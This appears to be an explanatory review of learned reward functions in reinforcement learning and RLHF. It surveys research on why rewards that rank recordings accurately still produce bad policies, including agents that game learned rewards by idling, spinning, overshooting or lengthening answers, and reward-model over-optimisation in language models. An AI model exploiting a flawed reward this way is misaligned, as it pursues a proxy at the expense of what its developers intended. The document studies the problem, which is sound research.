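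The two extra rankings corrected both errors, which is encouraging because they took so little effort. Anyone watching can see that a player who never releases the ball is playing badly. It is harder to know which behaviour needs ranking, and here the researchers already had both policies. The corrected predictions are also for the same two policies that supplied the new recordings, so we can't infer from them how the new rewards would score a different exploit.

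In Seaquest, the 5th percentile did not reveal that doing nothing was a poor policy. Doing nothing had a mean predicted return of 2,471.6 and a 5th percentile of 842.5, while no other policy tested there had a 5th percentile above 25.4. Its predicted reward per step was almost the same as policy D's, at about 0.025. Nearly all the sampled reward functions gave positive reward for staying alive, so the 5th percentile stayed high. Adding a single ranked recording of doing nothing lowered its mean predicted return to −321.7.

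How well the warning works also depends on how the samples are produced. The researchers tried two common substitutes for their method: training five T-REX networks separately, and randomly switching off parts of one network (dropout). With five networks, the 5th percentile in Beam Rider was very low for doing nothing, but also lower for policy D than for the much weaker policy A. With dropout, doing nothing had by far the highest 5th percentile in Breakout and Seaquest.

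Even the full method depends on the 64 numbers that describe each screen. If they omit something that matters to the true reward, every sampled reward will omit it too, and the samples may agree but be wrong. The researchers list among their assumptions that these numbers capture what matters. They have not yet trained policies to maximise a low estimate of return, which they leave to future work.

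### What a correlation plot leaves out

For the four trained Beam Rider policies, the correlation between mean predicted return and score is 0.998. The correlation between the number of steps and score is 0.997, so a reward of 1 for every step would have tracked score about as well. Adding the policy that does nothing lowers the correlation between predicted return and score to −0.13.

A plot of predicted against true returns can show that the two agree on the playthroughs it includes, but not that they agree on those an optimiser will find. The held-out playthroughs in the D-REX plots came from agents trained on the true reward, so they are unlikely to include behaviour that only the learned reward might encourage, such as sitting still for 100,000 steps.

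Predicted and true returns can also diverge when the trajectories are the same length. In another Beam Rider test, Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of two policies. The one trained on the game score earned 2,135 points and had a mean predicted return of 36.7. The one trained on the learned reward earned only 649 points, but its mean predicted return was 68.1. The 5th percentile of its predicted return was also higher, at 38.1 against 19.5, so even this low estimate didn't reveal the problem. The learned reward was still useful, although its predictions were too high for the policy optimised for it. Over whole games, policies trained on these learned rewards averaged more than 5,500 points.

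That test also included a policy from an earlier version of the method. The policy kept its ship between two lines of enemy fire by alternately pressing left and right, and it scored 2.2 points. Both the mean and the 5th percentile correctly ranked it last, though the researchers already knew about the trick.

Later work with robots also found that a strong correlation between predicted and true returns doesn't guarantee a good policy. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) applied T-REX to five manipulation tasks, with rankings computed from similarity scores instead of human judgements. Predicted returns correlated well with true returns in four tasks, on both training and unseen trajectories. Yet the policies trained on these rewards outperformed behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions, in only two. The comparison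 somewhat favours cloning, since it requires the recorded actions and T-REX doesn't. Some policies may also have failed because of poor optimisation, even with an adequate reward.

Extensions of D-REX still use the same kind of plot and the same precaution against idleness. *SPLASH!* (2025) learned a reward for a capture-the-flag task from noisy playthroughs, leaving out those that scored above 2 to test the reward on better play than it had been trained on. Its predicted returns deviated much less from the true returns than D-REX's did. The training data again included recordings of doing nothing, ranked below completely random play.

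A more demanding check compares the learned and true rewards only on behaviour that the learned reward rates highly, since optimisation will favour that behaviour. *IR³* (2026) does this for language models by reconstructing a known reward and comparing the reconstruction with the original. It reports an average rank correlation of 0.865 and an average overlap of 91.1% between the responses that each reward places in its top 10%. The overlap would reveal some disagreements that an overall correlation hides, but it covers only the responses in the test.

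Another option is to train the policy without letting it generate new behaviour. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from a ranked subset of recordings, uses it to label a much larger fixed dataset, and trains a policy on that dataset alone. Training therefore uses learned rewards only for recorded states, although the finished policy may still visit others.

The most direct test is to train a policy and measure its true return. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) did this with a physical robot learning to put a lid on a pot. The reward came from a model that interprets images and text, whose instructions were adjusted using demonstrations. Over three training runs, the robot succeeded about as often as it did when a hand-written success check supplied the reward. Without the adjustment, the model often classified failed attempts as successes, and the resulting policy was substantially weaker.

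## Why can a learned reward pass its tests and still produce a bad policy?

A reward network can rank unseen recordings almost perfectly and still be useless for training a policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, call this reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward has a low test error but a policy that maximises it gets a poor true return. They produced it in simulated robots, where they knew the true reward and had plenty of data, so they could rule out most of the ordinary explanations.

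### Three robot tasks

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on a person's arm.

For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward and then, much as D-REX does, made it take random actions with a fixed probability. They used six probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The resulting 324 recordings form 52,326 pairs, with error-free synthetic preference labels based on the true return. On 1,770 pairs of new recordings made in the same way, the reward network ordered 96.6% correctly in Reacher, 97.6% in Feeding and 92.8% in Itch Scratching.

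The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and scored both policies under both rewards. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Task | Reward used in training | Predicted return | True return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Learned | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reacher | True | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | Learned | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
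| Feeding | True | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | Learned | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Itch Scratching | True | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward has the higher predicted return but a much lower true return. The Reacher robot folds its arm and spins. The Itch Scratching robot turns the last section of its arm in a circle near the itch without scratching it.

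### Could the policy training be at fault?

In Reacher, the spinning policy has a predicted return of 45.0, while the policy trained on the true reward, which usually reaches the target, has only 3.4. If the learned reward were sound and the algorithm had failed to maximise it, the policy trained on the true reward would have the higher predicted return. The same algorithms also did well on all three tasks when they received the true reward. More training on the learned reward would probably raise the predicted return further without bringing the arm closer to the target.

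HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot, provides an example of a training failure. With 52,326 preferences, the policy trained on the learned reward had a predicted return of 191, while the policy trained on the true reward had 816. The learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, but the algorithm didn't find the better one. With only 780 preferences, the learned reward ranked the policies incorrectly, giving the one trained on the learned reward a predicted return of 1,608 and the one trained on the true reward 1,101. Tien and colleagues think more data was enough to correct the ranking because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input.

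### A spoon behind the head

The error in Feeding involves one of the network's inputs, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth in any direction. But in nearly every recording the spoon approaches from the front, where this coordinate is negative and rises to zero as the spoon arrives. A reward that rises with the coordinate therefore fits these recordings about as well as one that falls with distance.

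Suppose the true reward is $-|d|$ and the learned reward is $d$, where $d$ is the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive past it. At 20 cm in front of the mouth both rewards are −20, and at the mouth both are 0. At 20 cm past the mouth, the true reward is −20 but the learned reward is +20. The test recordings, like the training recordings, come mostly from in front of the mouth, where the two rewards are equal, so testing barely reveals the difference. A policy that maximises the learned reward moves the spoon past the mouth towards the head, and even behind it.

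Tien and colleagues traced such errors with gradient maps, which show how sensitive the learned reward is to small changes in each input. In Reacher, the learned reward rises slightly with the speed of the arm's joints, because fast-moving states happened to have somewhat higher true rewards in the training data. This hardly affects how the network ranks the recordings, where speeds are moderate. But a policy can spin the arm much faster, and a small weight multiplied by a huge speed outweighs everything else. The network correctly ranks a recording of a folded arm below one of a successful reach, but it gives a spinning folded arm a higher return than either.

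The test is also easier than the accuracy suggests. Assuming equal numbers of recordings at each noise level, about five in six pairs compare different amounts of noise. Almost any reward that penalises flailing will order most of those pairs correctly.

More data of the same kind did not reliably help. As the number of preferences in Reacher grew from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.2% and then to 96.6%, but the true return rose from −13.3 to −11.9 and then fell to −42.7. In Feeding, more preferences did raise the success rate, from 6% to 44% and then to 60%.

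### What makes misidentification worse

Tien and colleagues varied the network's inputs, its size and the labels. Distractor features, which are inputs that the true reward ignores, had a large effect in Reacher. The true reward there depends only on the distance to the target and the force of the action, but the network also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. The fewer of these distractors the network received, the better the policy did. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the true reward uses the misleading coordinate.

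Hiding features that the true reward uses can be disastrous. When the reward network received no information about the food, the Feeding policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same inputs hidden still succeeded 99% of the time, so the reward network needed this information even though the policy didn't. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the table, although the network had the food inputs in both cases. Results in this task evidently depend a good deal on the details of the set-up.)

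Labelling errors can also harm the policy without lowering test accuracy. In one experiment, a simulated labeller chose between recordings with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. The network's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policy did far worse. Some networks with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than networks that were trained on less data and reached only 98.5%.

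A larger reward network was no safer than a smaller one. EPIC distance measures how much two rewards disagree, ignoring harmless differences such as shaping. By this measure, the larger network was closer to the true reward on the training states (0.21 compared with 0.23) but further from it on the states that the policy visited (0.71 compared with 0.60).

No change of this kind helped with Itch Scratching. To scratch, the robot has to touch the target, move a minimum distance between contacts and not press too hard, and the network never learned to combine these conditions. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that indicates whether a scratch has occurred.

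To measure how far the policies moved away from the training data, they trained a classifier to distinguish the policies' state–action pairs from those in the training data. They used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Summed over both directions, the divergence in Feeding was 4.7 with full information and 45.7 with the food hidden. In Itch Scratching, it was 8.6 with the scratch indicator and 15.6 without it. Most comparisons show the same pattern. One exception is Reacher with the full dataset, where noisy labels lowered the divergence from 7.4 to 6.7. Misidentification is therefore often accompanied by a large shift, but can occur without one.

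### Choosing more informative comparisons

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) shows the same problem in six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent in the recordings always goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success. A network that learns to reward calm water will then reward the agent for standing still anywhere.

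Their remedy, IMPEC, keeps a probability distribution over the reward network's weights and picks the recording whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty about those weights. The labeller compares this recording with others that are already ranked until its place is clear. If ten recordings are ranked, about four comparisons are enough to place an eleventh, and its place implies a preference between it and each of the other ten.

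With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC raised the average return from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty grid and from 8.7 to 17.7 in a grid with lava, mainly because the network learned the spurious feature in fewer runs. In a task that required walking to a particular door, every method did badly.

Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong because they ran each method only five times. They also warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to labelling errors. IMPEC chooses from a fixed set of recordings, so it can help only if some of them, such as one in which the agent stops short of the goal, distinguish between the competing explanations.

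### When the reward is right but the goal is wrong

Goal misgeneralisation can produce similar behaviour even when the training reward is correct. Chen and colleagues give the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. The agent receives a correct reward for getting the coin, but it may learn to run to the right instead, and this causes failures only when the coin is somewhere else.

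An agent that runs past the coin gets a low return under the reward that trained it. If a reward network had instead learned to reward running right, it would predict a high return for the same run. Training on levels with the coin in different places should correct the first agent, because running right would no longer reliably earn the reward. It would not correct an agent trained on the reward network, because the network would still reward running right on every level.

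### Accuracy and policy quality in language models

Developers of language models usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. The robot experiments suggest that accuracy could be a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy performs. But a language model is already fairly competent before reinforcement learning starts, and developers often stop after a few passes through the prompts, so the policy has less opportunity to move far from familiar behaviour.

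Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold reward model, which stands in for the true reward, with the other nine as learned rewards. The researchers measured each policy's improvement in gold score as a share of the improvement from training on the gold reward itself. For example, if training on the gold reward raises the gold score by 2 and training on a learned reward raises it by 1.5, the policy has achieved 75% of the possible improvement.

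Accuracy had a rank correlation with this share of 0.61 for policies trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several answers. Accuracy is clearly informative here, although reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The experiment may overstate how informative accuracy is, because its reward models differ mainly in random label errors. A reward model that relies on a spurious feature can still have high accuracy if the test data contain the same feature.

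Later studies found weaker relationships. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained each of four language models with 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models with low scores on its benchmark tend to produce worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produce similarly good ones. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones.

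A benchmark may therefore help reject poor reward models without showing which of the decent ones is best. This can't fully explain the weak correlations, since Shang and colleagues chose reward models with widely varying scores. Part of the problem may be a mismatch between reward model and policy. *RewardBench 2* found that performance dropped considerably when the two came from different base models, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. The benchmarks themselves may also be part of the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models match individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks.

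### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Some accurate reward models produce poor policies even though they are not misidentified. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a language model usually gives one of three answers. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 can be perfectly accurate, but they provide a much weaker training signal than scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

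Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the variance of the reward model's scores, with the variance raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the limit ten times higher. The variance is measured over answers that the policy is likely to give, so training with the same reward model can be fast for one language model and slow for another.

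They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. One reward model kept the gold reward's order but squeezed the scores together. Despite its perfect accuracy, it raised the gold score more slowly than less accurate reward models, the best of which ordered only 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in the gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on those answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the researchers included the squeezed reward model, which they had built to make this point. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the improvement.

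The learned reward's accuracy matters more as training continues. With the less accurate rewards, the gold score levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. With a squeezed reward, unlike a misidentified one, the predicted return rises slowly along with the true return.

Researchers disagree about whether to test a reward model on the language model's own answers. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models, trained only on answers from a public dataset, ordered 76% of such answers correctly but only 59% of the language model's own. They found that reward models with this pattern worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the language model's own answers. Doing so raised the correlation between test results and policy quality from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. Their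 reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong, so perhaps none had a particular weakness on the language model's own answers for the test to detect.

### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, even the harmless ones. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy that chooses one answer from a finite set. Training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. So a bad answer with a wrong score generally doesn't become more likely if that score is still below average. An error on a very improbable answer also has little effect at first.

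Some errors in the learned reward even help. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the policy starts out giving the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training on the correct reward first makes the mediocre answer dominant, and the policy can keep giving it for a very long time. If the reward model mistakenly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

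Errors on improbable answers are provably harmless only below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time, so a policy trained for a long time may still find and exploit a rare error.

Shang and colleagues also tried a version of accuracy that does not penalise wrong orderings when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement also stayed below 0.4.

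### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Length is a common spurious feature in language models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer. Answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) describes a case much like the robot experiments. It compares two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing the better answer. The first scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1% on three benchmarks, and the second scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%. The researchers used each to train the same language model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. But on independent tests, the performance of the policy trained with the first reward model collapsed, while the other policy kept improving.

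The first reward model chose the right answer for a bad reason more often than the second. On the first benchmark, 59% of its correct choices came with unsound reasoning, compared with 40% for the second. In one example of this error, a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and a reward model prefers the sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

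Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if the reasoning was also sound. This score correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. However, they compared only a few reward models, including their own, and used another language model both to write the reference reasoning and to judge whether the reward models' reasoning matched it. A reward model's written reasoning may also differ from what determines its choice.

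The new score for sound reasoning is less convincing when the reward models are similar. Training one reward model for accuracy alone lowered this score on all three benchmarks, from 44.5% to 40.1% on the first. Yet the policy trained with that model did slightly better on the independent tests, averaging 59.4 instead of 59.1.

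## Does updating the reward while the policy learns close the gap?

In the earlier example with three states, the agent chose C because the network overrated it. If someone had watched the agent in C and ranked that behaviour below staying in A, training the network on a few such comparisons could have lowered the reward for C and raised the reward for A until the agent switched to A.

Researchers apply this idea in a loop. The agent trains for a while on the current learned reward, a labeller compares clips of its latest behaviour, the network trains on the new labels, and the agent resumes. The data therefore come to include new states as the policy reaches them. But the loop only produces labels for behaviour that the agent tries. If the network underrates a good policy, the agent may never try it, and no label will correct the error. Demonstrations can help because they show good behaviour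 that the agent hasn't discovered.

### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues used both demonstrations and human preferences. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent first learned to copy them. The labeller then compared 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips from the agent's early play to train the first version of the reward network.

In each of the 500 rounds of updating that followed, the agent trained for 100,000 decisions on a fixed reward, the labeller compared randomly chosen clips of the agent's latest play, and the network trained on all the labels collected so far. A full run used 6,800 labels and 50 million decisions. Other runs used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels.

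The table shows average scores for the demonstrator, an agent trained on the updated reward, and an agent trained on the game score. The labels were synthetic, and the software added some automatically by ranking demonstration clips above the agent's early play.

| Game | Demonstrator | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
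| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent trained on the learned reward beat the demonstrator's average in Breakout, Enduro and Pong. In five of the other six games, even the agent trained on the true reward scored less than the demonstrator, so much of the shortfall in those games probably comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm.

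In Seaquest, by contrast, the agent trained on the learned reward achieved only a small fraction of the score that the true reward made possible. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, which the agent never learned to do. Running out of air ended the game with only a small penalty, and the agent could make up for it by shooting enemies in the time it saved. The comparisons also didn't show how many more points the game gives for rescuing divers than for shooting. More labels of the same kind wouldn't necessarily have solved either problem.

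Demonstrations helped most in games where good play is hard to find by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from preference labels alone made no progress. In Enduro, where the demonstrator was relatively weak, the demonstrations lowered the agent's score.

The researchers stopped training and plotted the learned reward against the true reward to see how well they matched, with each summed over sequences of 25 and 1,000 decisions. With synthetic labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, especially over the longer sequences. Games with rare rewards were harder to learn because most pairs of short clips contain no points, so the labeller can only call them equal.

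In Enduro, the network's training loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, yet its rewards correlated strongly with the score. The game awards points continuously according to speed, so nearly identical clips can differ by a point. The network failed to order many of these pairs but learned to penalise crashes, which matter much more.

### The same reward, frozen

A fully trained reward network should make the task easier for a new agent because the agent gets good rewards from the start. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward network from the most successful run in each game and training a new agent on it from scratch.

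The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward kept changing, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Plots of one run for each of these three games show over-optimisation, with the predicted return rising steeply while the true return collapses.

The researchers attribute the exploits to rewards that the network times imprecisely. Suppose a network rewards the screens leading up to a treasure instead of the moment the player picks it up. In ordinary play every approach ends with the treasure, so the predicted and true returns agree over 1,000 decisions. But an agent that repeatedly approaches and backs away can collect the learned reward without ever earning the points.

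The frozen network had already trained on all 6,800 labels, so a shortage of labels can't explain the difference. Those labels described what the first agent did as it learned, and the second agent could behave differently as it learned. While the reward is still being updated, an exploit earns a high predicted reward only until the labeller has seen enough clips of it. When the reward was updated during training, the researchers saw the score fall temporarily as the predicted return rose, particularly when the labels contained mistakes, but exploits persisted only with a frozen reward. An agent's success with a reward network that trained alongside it is therefore weak evidence that another agent can safely use the same network.

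Christiano and colleagues had earlier compared labels collected throughout training with labels collected only at the beginning. They used 700 synthetic labels for each simulated robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. Collecting all the labels at the beginning generally led to poor results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

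They attribute this to the change in the states an agent visits as it learns, which means a network trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player mostly misses the ball, so clips of its play show little about how to win a rally. This is a weaker test of freezing than using a fully trained reward, because labels from early play are bound to omit most good behaviour. The later experiment trained the network on labels from a complete, successful run, and agents still exploited the learned reward in three games.

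### When the labeller wants something else

Updating brings the learned reward closer to the labels, which may differ from the true reward. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with human labellers did clearly worse than those trained with synthetic labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, although the updates continued throughout training. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers preferred hitting the ball, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

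The labellers also seemed to favour clips in which the agent explored in particular directions. These labels trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistaken. Synthetic labels with similar error rates had little effect in most games but considerably harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

Human labels also arrive late. People labelled new clips about every six hours. In that time, the agent completed about 12 rounds, or 1.2 million decisions. An agent that discovers an exploit just after a labelling session can keep using it until the next one.

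### A classifier as the reward

Adversarial imitation updates the reward without asking for any new labels. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's. Its output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state–action pair came from the demonstrator. The agent's reward is

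$$\hat r(s,a) = -\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big),$$

which is high when the pair looks like the demonstrator's. Training alternates between running the policy, updating the discriminator on the new trajectories, and changing the policy to earn more of this reward.

If the demonstrator takes an action in some state three times as often as the agent, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If the ratio is reversed, the output is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. The agent therefore shifts towards actions it takes less often than the demonstrator. Once its behaviour matches the demonstrator's, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair they visit, and the reward is 0.69 for all of them.

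The policy is then as good as the demonstrator's, but the reward contains no information about the task. Two policies with the same visitation distribution have the same return under any reward, including the true one, so the agent doesn't need a correct reward to match the demonstrator. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, questions whether the method counts as inverse reinforcement learning, because the method doesn't recover the reward function.

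The method worked well in Ho and Ermon's tests on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder tasks, its policies nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, they matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while copying the expert's actions directly never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. But direct copying needed fewer demonstrations in Reacher, which uses a two-jointed arm.

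Matching the demonstrator also limits how good the policy can become. If an agent discovers tunnelling in Breakout and the demonstrator never tunnelled, the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's play from the demonstrator's and will give it a low reward. Adversarial imitation therefore suits tasks with a good demonstrator, whereas rewards learned from rankings or preferences can lead to better play than any demonstrator's.

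### Matching a few averages

Earlier methods matched only certain features of behaviour. Ho and Ermon describe two of them, one by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2004) and the other by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire (2007). The designer chooses features $f_1, \dots, f_d$ and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Let $F_\pi$ be the list of average discounted totals of these features under policy $\pi$, and $F_E$ the same list for the demonstrator. For any weights $w$ whose squares add up to at most 1,

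$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_E)| = |w \cdot (F_\pi - F_E)| \le \lVert F_\pi - F_E \rVert.$$

If the agent's feature totals are close to the demonstrator's, their returns are close under every reward of this kind, so the agent can match the demonstrator's return without identifying the true weights.

For example, suppose the features in Breakout are bricks broken and balls hit. The demonstrator's totals are 15 and 20, and the agent's are 14.7 and 20.4. The distance between the two lists is 0.5, so the returns differ by at most 0.5 under any allowed weights. If only bricks count, the agent's return is 0.3 lower than the demonstrator's.

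Abbeel and Ng's approach looks for the weights under which the agent falls furthest short of the demonstrator. Here they are 0.6 for breaking a brick and −0.8 for hitting the ball, because the agent breaks slightly too few bricks and hits the ball slightly too often. These weights are useful for making a small correction to this agent, but they are a bad reward for training a new one, because the demonstrator's return under them is −7, while an agent that never touches the ball gets 0. One way to detect such a reward is to train a new agent on it, as Gleave and colleagues did with adversarially learned rewards.

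Syed and Schapire's version requires the weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1. The designer must know that each feature is desirable, but the policy can then be provably better than the demonstrator. If it breaks 16 bricks and hits 21 balls, one more of each than the demonstrator, it scores exactly 1 higher whatever the weights are.

Both guarantees fail if the true reward depends on something the features omit. Ho and Ermon tested versions of both methods on Ant, the four-legged robot, and the resulting policies were consistently worse than choosing actions at random. A neural network discriminator doesn't require anyone to choose features, but it needs enough demonstrations to learn which differences matter.

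### Staying alive and ending early

The formula that converts the discriminator's output into a reward can favour some behaviour regardless of the demonstrations. The reward above is never negative, so each extra step can only increase the return. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows this in a task where the demonstrator goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An agent that goes back from the second state to the first once before finishing can get a higher return than one that copies the demonstrator.

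The best discriminator for these two trajectories outputs 0.5 for the step from the first state to the second, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. The corresponding rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal has a return of 1.78, and going back once has a return of 2.44. The discriminator correctly gives the step back no reward, but the detour still increases the return because the agent repeats the first step and is rewarded for it again.

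Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. An agent trained this way, without demonstrations, earned about 1,000 points per episode, roughly a third of the expert's total and more than a policy that copied the demonstrations. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward is enough to train it to stay upright. The constant survival reward in Brown and colleagues' Atari tests did well in some games for the same reason.

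Another common reward, $\log D(s,a)$, is never positive. It suits tasks that the agent should finish quickly, but in other tasks the agent can learn to end the episode as soon as possible. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a variant intended to recover a reusable reward, uses $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's unskilled behaviour from the demonstrations, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early.

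In all three cases the reward after the end of an episode is implicitly zero, which is better than a negative reward and worse than a positive one. Kostrikov and colleagues instead treat the end as a state that lasts forever and let the discriminator learn that state's reward. If the agent falls over and the demonstrator doesn't, the discriminator can penalise the ending. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks. The agent learned quickly with this correction, but with the positive reward and no correction it failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

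*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that the correction can hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them are successful. Continued updating alone doesn't remove these biases, because they come from the reward's formula and the treatment of episode endings.

### Rewards from expert text

Researchers were applying adversarial imitation to small language models in 2018, as *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) notes. More recent work applies similar methods to larger models, often in subjects with many examples of good answers but no program that can check a new one. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a language model learns to write answers like an expert's while a critic learns to distinguish its answers from the expert's. Both models reason before they respond and learn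 through reinforcement learning. The training data can be ordinary questions and answers, such as highly rated posts on Stack Exchange.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the expert's written reasoning. The discriminator's positive examples include the language model's own attempts that reach the expert's final answer, and its negative examples include attempts that don't. An ordinary discriminator stops providing useful rewards when the policy matches the expert. This one can still separate correct attempts from incorrect ones, but only for questions whose final answers a program can compare.

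*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* learns a reward from reference answers, without needing the expert's reasoning or a program that checks correctness. It presents joint training of the reward and policy as a response to the limitations of static reward models.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, return to a method closer to feature matching. Their discriminator separates expert answers from the model's using only a small set of features, which makes the learned reward explicit and easy to inspect. They report improvements both for a base model and for one already trained on demonstrations. As with the older methods, better answers don't imply that the reward is correct, and a policy can exploit the reward by neglecting any aspect of quality that the features leave out.

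### Four rounds of retraining

More direct evidence about the gap comes from rewards learned from preferences. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) trained a 410-million-parameter language model over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better answers, and a much smaller reward model learned from these choices. The policy then trained on the new reward for 6,000 steps. Most configurations had eight runs.

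In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at large KL divergences. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

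Training the reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of this advantage comes from having four times as much data by the last round. But a reward model trained only on the latest preferences also did much better than the first-round model, which used the same number of prompts. Fresh labels on the current policy's answers therefore seem to help even when the amount of data stays the same.

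When each reward model had 70 million parameters, averaging the models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, using their average or lowest score came close to the results of pooling all the data.

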